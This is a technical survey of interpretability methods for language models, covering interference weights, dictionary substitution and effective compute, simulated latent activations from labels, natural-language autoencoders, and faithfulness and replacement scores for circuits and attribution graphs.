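A trained network can contain connections that don't help it, because superposition forces its features to share dimensions. In the example with three colors on a plane, the directions for red and green have a dot product of −0.5, so a later unit that reads green also receives a negative input whenever red is on, even if the model has no use for that connection. A 2025 toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, has such weights. Researchers call them interference weights when they are useless or harmful.

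Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and latent on the units it feeds into. This produced about 331 million weights, all of which pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

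In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Its effect is tiny, however. The researchers measure a weight's effectiveness by how much it changes the output probabilities. If a weight adds an amount $a$ to the score of one token with probability $p$, and affects no other token, its effectiveness in that context is approximately

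$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.01%, and another adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 30%. The second weight is a quarter the size but has about 130 times the effect. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove a large weight toward a token that other parts of the model already make very unlikely.

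Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, meaning that the loss rose without them, but the middle of the range was a mix of helpful and harmful weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average. Even after this pruning, a person would have tens of millions of weights left to interpret in a single-layer model.

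The model was very small. Its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Some of the transcoder's latents also had several meanings. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens directly, so it can't be an artifact of a dictionary.

Interference of this kind would also be hard to recognize as noise. It comes from fixed weights, so it has the same effect each time and remains when researchers train a new dictionary. Removing it can change the output consistently, as removing real structure would. To tell interference from real structure, researchers have to check whether removing it makes the model's predictions better or worse, over enough text to measure a very small difference.

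## How well does a model predict when it runs only on labeled latents?

Researchers can insert a dictionary's output into a model in place of the original activations and measure how well the model still predicts text. When GPT-4 runs on the full reconstruction of one layer, it predicts about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In a much smaller model, researchers replaced one MLP block with latents whose activations a language model had guessed from their labels. The smaller model then predicted text about as poorly as it would with the block deleted.

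### Three substitutions

Let $z_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its direction and $b$ the decoder's offset. Let $N$ be the set of latents with acceptable labels, and let $\hat z_i$ be the activation that a reader predicts for latent $i$ from its label and the text. Researchers can then replace the original activation with any of these:

$$\text{full: } b+\sum_i z_i d_i \qquad \text{labeled-only: } b+\sum_{i\in N} z_i d_i \qquad \text{simulated: } b+\sum_{i\in N} \hat z_i d_i$$

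The full run tests only the dictionary. If the model's predictions get worse, the dictionary has missed or distorted something they depend on. The run doesn't use labels, so an unlabeled dictionary could get a perfect result.

The labeled-only run tests whether the labeled latents carry the information the model needs for prediction. It doesn't test whether the labels are right, because the encoder still computes the latents' values from the model's own activations. Swapping the labels of two latents wouldn't change the model's predictions.

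In the simulated run, the latents' activations are predicted from their labels instead of computed by the encoder, so a wrong or vague label puts wrong activations into the model. Of the three runs, only this one tests whether a person who knew the labels could work out what the model represents.

Experiments that run a model on only its labeled latents are hard to find. Gao and colleagues measure how much performance a model loses when it uses only the parts that people can interpret, but they use simulated activations. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) zeroes out parts of a transcoder, but only as a baseline for its simulated latents.

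The experiment would take fairly little work, since labels and label scores already exist for many dictionaries. Researchers could raise the score a label needs to pass step by step and measure how the loss grows as more latents count as unlabeled. Adding the reconstruction error back in would separate the effect of missing labels from the dictionary's other failures.

How well the model predicts would probably depend heavily on dense latents, since Deng and colleagues found that removing dense activity badly damaged a Gemma model's predictions. Treating dense latents as unlabeled could therefore make a model predict badly even if 99% of the dictionary had good labels.

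### From loss to training compute

Researchers have often run models with the full reconstruction inserted. They usually report loss recovered, a score that looks high because its baseline is the very poor loss the model gets when the replaced activations are set to zero. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure. But with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4's loss is what would be expected of a model trained with only 10% of its compute. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, lists this among the method's limitations.

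The conversion uses a scaling law, a curve that describes how loss falls as developers spend more compute on training. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would get below. The effective compute is the point $C'$ at which the curve reaches the damaged model's loss. As a share of the original compute, it is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{inserted}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{intact}} - L_\infty}\right)^{-1/b}$$

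A hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 when intact and 10.0 when the activation is zeroed, with $L_\infty = 1.66$ and $b = 0.15$.

| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 2.04 | 99.5% | 48% |
| 2.14 | 98.3% | 10% |
| 2.40 | 95.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.60 | 92.5% | 0.1% |

When the model ran only on the labeled latents of the invented dictionary in the first section, its loss was 2.60. The 92.5% seemed high there, but it corresponds to a thousandth of the compute. The figures at the bottom of the table depend heavily on the assumed curve. If $L_\infty$ were 1.5, the last figure would be 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

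Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made a broader version of this criticism. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time typically made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers report loss on a linear scale, which hides this, because going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first increase undoes far more training. A dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Bushnaq considered loss recovered especially misleading because readers can't interpret it without the intact model's loss and the baseline, which papers don't always report. The missing numbers also made Bushnaq's own estimates rough. The GPT-4 dictionary had the best result that Bushnaq knew of.

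Leo Gao largely agreed with the criticism, and proposed also judging dictionaries by whether people can write explanations that give necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to fire. Neel Nanda also thought the criticism was right, but said the correct scaling curve is usually hard to find. He guessed that dictionaries can be useful even if substituting them into a model makes it perform like one trained with much less compute, and wanted researchers to focus more on how well dictionaries work on practical tasks.

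Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the study of gated SAEs, gave practical reasons for the zero baseline. Using zero allowed comparisons with Anthropic's earlier work, and an average activation requires a choice of text to average over. Conmy also objected that effective compute takes a lot of work to calculate because it requires data on smaller models. An easier improvement is to use the average activation anyway, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does, so that a reconstruction scores 0 if it does no better than the average.

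Effective compute is the more informative measure, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation a dictionary captures. A model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute handles grammar and common facts well, and most of the extra compute goes into rarer knowledge and harder predictions. A dictionary that lost only this rarer knowledge and these harder predictions would have low effective compute, even if it captured most of what the model does on a typical token. The GPT-4 figure also comes from just one layer and 64-token passages, which Gao and colleagues say may be too short to show the model's most interesting behavior.

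### Replacing several layers at once

To run a model on latents throughout, researchers would have to replace many layers together. Each dictionary would then receive activations changed by earlier replacements, a kind of input it was not trained on.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of replacing several residual stream activations. In the teacher-forced version, every dictionary receives the activation from an untouched run of the model. In the online version, the dictionaries work in sequence during a single run, so errors can build up.

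They replaced four, five or seven of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents with 160 active per token. In the online version, ordinary dictionaries raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by 80% to 91%.

One possible cause is that neighboring layers contain much of the same information, which ordinary dictionaries learn separately at each layer. Poduval and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map with an offset from each selected layer to the next, and trained the later dictionary only on what the map failed to predict. To rebuild a layer's activation, they apply the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and add the new dictionary's output. The online loss increase fell by about half, to between 0.74 and 1.09. The teacher-forced increase was no more than 0.06, so most of the remaining online increase comes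 from errors that build up between layers.

In Pythia-1.4B, the new dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%), but their teacher-forced loss was lower at every level of sparsity. Their online loss was also lower with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary dictionaries did better when very few were active. In the Qwen3 dictionaries of He and colleagues, allowing more active latents barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

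Some of the improvement in *ReSAE* may come from using more latents. An ordinary dictionary rebuilds the last of seven layers from 160 active latents, while the new method also uses the latents of the six earlier layers, up to 1,120 in total. An ordinary dictionary with a similar number of active latents would be a fairer comparison.

The cost of replacing several layers is also hard to predict from replacing each one alone. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the loss increase from replacing layer $\ell$ alone and $\Delta_S$ is the increase from replacing all the layers in a set $S$, the difference is

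$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_\ell$$

For ordinary dictionaries in Pythia, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum of the separate damages, especially with few active latents. This could happen if the dictionaries lose some of the same information, since a model can only lose it once. With the new method, the joint damage was much closer to that sum at 80 or more active latents.

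### Predicting activations from token patterns

Gao and colleagues made an early simulated run on GPT-2 Small, using token patterns instead of English labels as explanations. For each of up to 16 passages that activated a latent, an algorithm found the shortest ending that still activated it to at least half strength. The algorithm then tested which tokens in that ending could be replaced with a wildcard. They used the resulting patterns to predict the latent's activation on new text.

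These predictions are often wrong, so the researchers rescaled them. If $s$ is the predicted activation and $z$ the true one, the factor that minimizes the average squared error is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,z]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Suppose a pattern matches ten tokens and predicts an activation of 2 on each, but the latent's activation is 2 on only six of them and 0 on the other four. The factor is 24/40 = 0.6, so the model receives an activation of 1.2 on all ten tokens. A useless pattern would get a factor close to zero, so it would do little harm.

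The simulated latents explained more of GPT-2 Small than pairs of adjacent tokens alone could. Results were better for larger dictionaries and for those with fewer active latents. Quality varied a lot between latents. One pattern found 56% of the tokens it should have, and 97% of the tokens it picked out were correct. For another, these figures were 5% and 6%. The patterns are too simple to express most meanings, so this experiment gives little indication of how well English labels would do.

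### Rewriting an MLP block from its labels

To test English labels, Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to replace the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. A linear shortcut from input to output made it more accurate. An automated pipeline then wrote a one-sentence label for every latent.

The reader, Llama 3 8B, was given each latent's label and a piece of text, and rated from zero to nine how strongly the last token fit the label. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama assigned to each. They did this for every latent on about 10,000 pieces of text, which took 327 million predictions.

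Llama predicted high activations several orders of magnitude too often. To correct this, the researchers used quantile normalization, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of its true activations. An average latent is active on about 0.1% of tokens, so only its ten highest predictions out of 10,000 would stay above zero. The highest would get a value typical of the latent's strongest activations, and the others would get progressively lower values. The researchers then kept the 32 largest predicted activations on each token and passed them to the transcoder's decoder.

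To put the damage in context, they compared the loss with that of earlier checkpoints, saved copies of Pythia from partway through training.

| What replaces the MLP block | Pythia checkpoint with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with true activations | 25% of the training data |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated | 10 to 15% |
| Zeros | About the same as with simulated activations |

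The percentages are approximate because the checkpoints' loss on this text didn't fall steadily during training. The results were similar for a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the same layer, although its full reconstruction only matched a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

The researchers also simulated only some of the latents and used true activations for the rest. Simulating the latents with the best detection scores worsened the model's predictions less than simulating a random selection, which worsened them more than setting those randomly selected latents to zero. Without quantile normalization, simulating even 20% of latents spoiled the predictions, and simulating all of them made the model predict about as badly as one that had barely started training.

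Their explanation is that the labels lead to far too many false positives. On each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are inactive. Wrongly turning on 1% of the inactive ones would give about 327 false activations, ten times the number of true ones. The measured specificity, the share of inactive latents that the reader correctly leaves off, was only around 80%, which means more than 6,500 latents are wrongly active on every token. Even if the reader found all 32 true ones, only one in 200 of its positive answers would be right. For half of them to be right, specificity would have to be 99.9%.

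Quantile normalization removes most false positives but also many correct predictions. Keeping only the 32 largest values doesn't solve the problem either, because the right latents may not have the largest values.

A balanced detection test would hardly reveal this problem, because a reader that accepted every activating passage and wrongly accepted 1% of the others would score 0.995.

### Labels, reader or test?

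Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the labels, and they have some evidence for this. Latents with high-scoring labels had fewer false positives and misses, and simulating them did less damage. The pipeline also labels each latent separately, so it can give several latents nearly the same label. If ten latents respond to "stop" in different phrases and all have the label "the word stop", the reader will turn on all ten whenever the word appears. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents so it can describe how they differ.

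The reader probably causes some of the errors. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and it judged each label separately, without information about the other candidate latents. A reader that compared the same labels with one another could choose the best matches. Using a somewhat larger reader probably wouldn't be enough to fix the errors, since moving from an 8B scorer to a 70B one raised scores only slightly in the detection tests by Paulo and colleagues. Nobody seems to have repeated the rewriting experiment with one of the far stronger models of 2026.

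The test itself also makes the labels look worse than they are. After quantile normalization, a latent's predicted activations have about the same average square as its true ones. If $\rho = \mathbb{E}[z\hat z]/\mathbb{E}[z^2]$ measures how well they agree, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(z-\hat z)^2 = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

Setting the latent to zero gives an error of $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, so predictions have a smaller error than zeros only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. For a rare latent, $\rho$ is close to the ordinary correlation, and the labels from Llama 3.1 70B in Paulo and colleagues' study had a simulation score of only 0.29. At $\rho = 0.3$, the predictions have an error 40% larger than zeros do, even though they contain information about the latent.

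Rescaling the predictions, as Gao and colleagues did, would avoid this. The best factor is $\rho$, which gives an error of $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$. This is never higher than the error from zeroing, but at $\rho = 0.3$ it is only 9% lower. Simulated latents might therefore do better than zeros in a fairer test, but labels of this quality would still replace very little of the block's computation. Squared error is only a rough guide to next-token loss, and the errors of different latents could add up or partly cancel.

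The small amount of calibration data was another limitation. With 10,000 pieces of text, the cutoff for an average latent depends on about ten predictions, and with 1,000 it depends on one. Results were much worse with 1,000. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the true distribution on the test text itself, simulated latents did better than zeros. That uses information that wouldn't be available in a real prediction, but they expect that calibrating on 100,000 pieces of text would have a similar effect, which they didn't have the budget to test.

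The labels also had little room to improve the model's predictions. Even with the true activations, the model only reached the level of the 25% checkpoint, and with the block removed entirely it was still at roughly 10 to 15%. Differences between sets of labels would be easier to see in a block that had a larger effect on predictions. Even perfect labels would not describe what the transcoder's linear shortcut computes, because the shortcut bypasses the latents.

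### Rebuilding activations from free text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a single activation into a few snippets of text, and the second turns that text back into an activation. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

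English text can therefore convey much of the information in an activation, at least to a reader trained to use it. But the writer in this method is given the activation it describes. In the rewriting experiment, the labels were fixed in advance, and the reader had to predict from the text which latents would be active. That task is much harder, and it is closer to explaining how the model computes its activations.

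Training the reader also creates a problem, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could do this without describing the activation correctly, just as a passport number identifies a traveler without describing them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden code in the texts. Paraphrasing a text, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. Removing true claims about the input hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although this varied a lot between passages. But the texts contained many false claims, and the rate of false claims barely changed as the reconstructions improved. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that better reconstruction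 doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate description.

The researchers also edited the text describing an activation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and inserted it into the model at a single token. The original text was for the end of a line of verse, where Claude was apparently planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and they changed it to fit "mouse". With the rebuilt activation, Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the next line with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because its plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

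Llama 3 8B had no training on the transcoder's labels, so it could use only their ordinary meaning. A model trained on them would probably do better in the rewriting experiment, but its success would be weaker evidence that a person could use them.

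## How much of a behavior passes through features and how much through error terms?

In most of the graphs that researchers have scored, about 60 to 80% of the influence on a model's output traces back to the prompt through dictionary latents alone. The rest passes through error nodes, which carry whatever the dictionary did not reconstruct. These figures include latents that nobody has labeled. For one factual prompt, the share that ran only through named latents was 53% when the names were generated automatically and 30% when a person wrote them.

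### Circuits made of latents and error nodes

Inserting a dictionary into a model shows how much worse the model's predictions get on all kinds of text. A circuit shows which latents produce a single behavior, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

Marks and colleagues built such circuits for Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. A reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation, so the researchers can treat latents and errors as parts of the model without changing its output. Each latent and each error becomes a single node, even though a latent's activation is one number and an error is a list of numbers.

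To find the nodes that matter, they use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but the node takes the value $a'$ that it has on the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(\text{first input, with } a \text{ set to } a') - m(\text{first input})$$

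Running the model once for every node would take too long, so the researchers estimate each node's effect from the metric's slope. If a latent is at 0 on the first input and 2 on the second, and $m$ rises by 1.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 3. A more accurate version averages the slope over ten points between the two values. The researchers build the circuit from nodes with effects above a threshold and select the edges between them in a similar way.

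### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit $C$ is working. Every other node is set to its average value over the dataset, calculated separately for each position in the sentence:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average value. If the metric is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

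For verb agreement, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes from layer 2 on accounted for most of the model's performance, but these circuits could include error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage, which makes sense because each of these outputs is only one addition to the residual stream. The dictionaries' errors held only 1 to 15% of the activations' variance, so even a small error can be essential to a behavior.

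Marks and colleagues measure completeness as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the ideal score is 0. Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place.

The model therefore needs both the latents and the errors. Ablation can't measure how much of the behavior each accounts for, because if removing either one destroys the behavior, each seems responsible for 100% of it.

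The circuit that the researchers annotated by hand was also much less faithful than the larger ones. They chose a high threshold to keep the work manageable, which left 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause. Human raters had found the latents in such circuits clearer than random ones, but these 86 nodes accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance (a faithfulness of 0.21).

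### The choice of ablation

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the nodes left out of the circuit. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training program, describe a component that outputs the same nonzero value on every prompt in the dataset. Replacing that value with zero can ruin the model's answer, but replacing it with the component's value from another prompt changes nothing. A circuit that omits this component can therefore score very badly with the first method and very well with the second.

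Average values also give the circuit some information that it doesn't have to compute. In a dataset where every sentence has a noun followed by a relative clause, the averages contain that structure, so faithfulness measures only the part of the behavior that depends on differences between sentences.

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments often vary and shows, using three published circuits, that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details.

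Backup components can make a circuit look complete when it isn't. In one of Niels and Iván's examples, node A does the first half of a task and node B1 does the second. B1 also suppresses B2, which takes over if B1 is removed. A circuit of A and B1 performs as well as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. But B2, the only node outside the circuit, scores 0.5 by itself, so the completeness measure that Marks and colleagues use would show that the circuit leaves out something the model could use.

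A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if it leaves out nodes that hurt performance. Averaging faithfulness over individual prompts makes this problem worse, because the denominator, the full model's score minus the empty circuit's, is tiny for some prompts. If the full model scores 0.5, the empty circuit 0.4 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is 5. A few prompts like this can distort the average.

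### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's output gives the replacement model, whose attention layers work as usual. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

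The replacement model therefore differs from the original on half of these predictions, which makes it a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers build a corrected copy of the replacement model. They add the reconstruction errors back in, and they fix how much each token attends to the others and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

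The attribution graph shows how this copy works. The copy holds attention and rescaling fixed, so the direct effect of one node on another is linear, and a latent's input is the sum of its incoming links. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where the errors came from.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarize how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation. It first divides the absolute value of each link by the sum of the absolute values of all links into the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. The influence $I_u$ of node $u$ on the output is then the sum of the strengths of all paths from $u$ to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its normalized links.

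The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens rather than error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_u}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_u + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_u}$$

The completeness score is an average over nodes. If $e_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v I_v\,(1 - e_v)}{\sum_v I_v}$$

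where the sum covers the nodes that have inputs, and the output has an influence of 1. Higher is better here, unlike for the completeness measure of Marks and colleagues.

For example, a graph might have one latent, F. The output gets 0.8 of its input from F and 0.2 from an error node. F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The error nodes have influences of 0.2 and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which add up to 0.6, so the replacement score is $0.4/(0.4+0.6) = 0.4$.

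For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from a latent. F has a weight of 0.8 and gets 0.5 of its input from a token:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it is calculated one step at a time. It counts the link from F to the output in full, even though half of F's input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only paths that avoid error nodes all the way back to the prompt.

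The gap therefore grows with the length of the paths. If every node gets a share $q$ of its input from latents or tokens, and every path has $n$ links, completeness is $q$ and the replacement score is $q^n$. This fits an example from Ameisen and colleagues, which used a prompt about contacting a patent examiner by telephone. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37.

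For another prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. The formula gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual scores. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from its shorter paths. But the transcoder may combine into one step what the original model computes in several. Ameisen and colleagues found a case where latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another across layers in the per-layer graph, but the cross-layer graph didn't show this.

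### Scores from 2026

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and report scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues got lower scores for the larger Qwen3-8B. They compared four ways of choosing which latents are active, using the same 100 prompts for each.

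| Graphs | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| The same prompt, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, average of 100 prompts | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.89 to 0.90 |

The choice of prompts probably explains some of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but was not nearly certain of it, and where that token was rare and had not already appeared. Larger models may also be harder to reconstruct.

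Completeness scores may not be comparable between studies. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a program could either leave them out of the average or count them as fully explained. The second choice would raise the completeness of the graph with one latent from 0.67 to 0.79 without changing its replacement score. Such a difference could explain why the graphs for Qwen3-8B have much higher completeness than the patent example at about the same replacement score.

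A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better replacement score. In the Qwen3-8B comparison, a transcoder that left 32% of the variance unexplained had a slightly higher replacement score (0.589) than one that left 28% unexplained (0.577). The first had 452 active latents per token instead of 360, which Zhuo and colleagues say gave influence more paths. In the extreme case, a graph that includes all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out, even though many neurons are hard to label.

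A closer match to the original model's predictions doesn't always come with a higher replacement score. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications of attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. In one experiment on GPT-2, they trained the transcoders further to keep the model's predictions closer to the original when all the transcoders ran together. The difference in predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for each other's errors, which would improve the predictions without making any single reconstruction more accurate.

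### What do the error nodes do?

An error node could affect the output because it contains information that the behavior depends on, or mainly because it keeps activations within the range that later layers normally receive. Removing the node would damage the model in either case.

Marks and colleagues found circuits that give some evidence for the first role. They chose nodes by swapping in values from a similar sentence with a different grammatical number, and some error nodes passed the threshold for inclusion. If an error node only kept activations in their normal range, the swapped-in value should have worked about as well as the original. So these error nodes probably contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

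An error term can affect a behavior without containing a concept that the dictionary lacks. If the dictionary has a latent for plural subjects but makes its activation too low, the missing part ends up in the error. Swapping the error between sentences would then affect the verb, although the concept already has a latent and an ordinary name. Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits from better dictionaries attributed less of the total effect to error nodes, as one would expect if some of the errors came from the dictionary.

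Error nodes can make up almost the whole graph when a prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal. A high average score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that features will explain what a model does with prompts designed to confuse it. Lindsey and colleagues also report that graphs often contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

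### Pruning and negative links

A full attribution graph can have millions of links, so researchers keep only the most influential parts and count the rest as error. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed latent's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position.

For a prompt about completing an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness score of 0.87 with a graph of 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The 55-node graph uses their default setting. It scores lower than the largest graph because it has fewer nodes for a person to read, even though both come from the same transcoder. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the graph.

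Lindsey and colleagues found that it works best to train a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, and then prune. Training directly for the final number gives a lower replacement score at the same size.

Taking absolute values also affects the scores. Suppose an output receives +5 from one latent, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 10, so the error node's share is 10%. But the net input is 2, and the error node's +1 is half of that.

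*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which studies a model's own components instead of latents, reports that cancellation on this scale is common. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favor. A prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 components when Oskin measured them by their share of the absolute total, but on dozens when the measure was their share of the net total.

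Oskin considers the net total the correct one, but it has drawbacks for attribution graphs. In the example, it would give the first latent a share of 250%. A latent that suppresses a wrong answer may also be important to the explanation. Absolute values keep such latents in the graph, but they can make the error nodes look less important than they are.

### What a perfect score would leave out

The graphs show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the correct answer was B. The graph traced the answer to latents that fire after "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The links in this graph run through latents, so they raise both scores even though the graph leaves out that step.

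The graphs also leave out inactive latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people suppress latents that lead the model to say it can't answer. The suppressed latents don't appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because they are inactive.

The added errors guarantee that the corrected copy's output matches the original model's whatever the latents do, so the copy can also get the right output in the wrong way. To check for this, the researchers changed a latent's activation in both the copy and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match got much worse over several layers. In another test, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. The graphs are a reasonable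 source of hypotheses about what the model does, but researchers still need to test each hypothesis on the model.

### Counting only named latents

Neither score depends on labels. In the graph with one latent, the replacement score is 0.4 whether or not anyone knows what F represents. If unlabeled latents counted as errors and F had no label, the score would be 0.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculated scores of this kind for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their method runs each latent in the graph on a few related prompts and names it by fixed rules. One latent, for example, fired on "is" in the original prompt and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. On the other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method named it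 "Say (capital)".

The graph had 1,182 latents after pruning, and the method put 458 of them into eight named groups. A person who had labeled the graph for the same prompt on Neuronpedia chose only 21 latents.

| Latents that count | Number | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In automatically named groups | 458 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Labeled by a person | 21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Named latents have more influence on average than unnamed ones. The automatic groups contain 39% of the latents but carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. The latents that the person labeled make up less than 2% of the total but carry 30% of the influence. A person who labels a graph by hand will usually start with the most influential latents and stop when the main mechanism is clear, so the unlabeled latents aren't necessarily hard to name.

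The automatic names are also broad. Each one covers 57 latents on average, so a name such as "Texas" doesn't distinguish between the latents in its group. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single latent was active on all twelve. The name "say 'during'" would be roughly right for each active latent but would leave out the contexts in which it fires.

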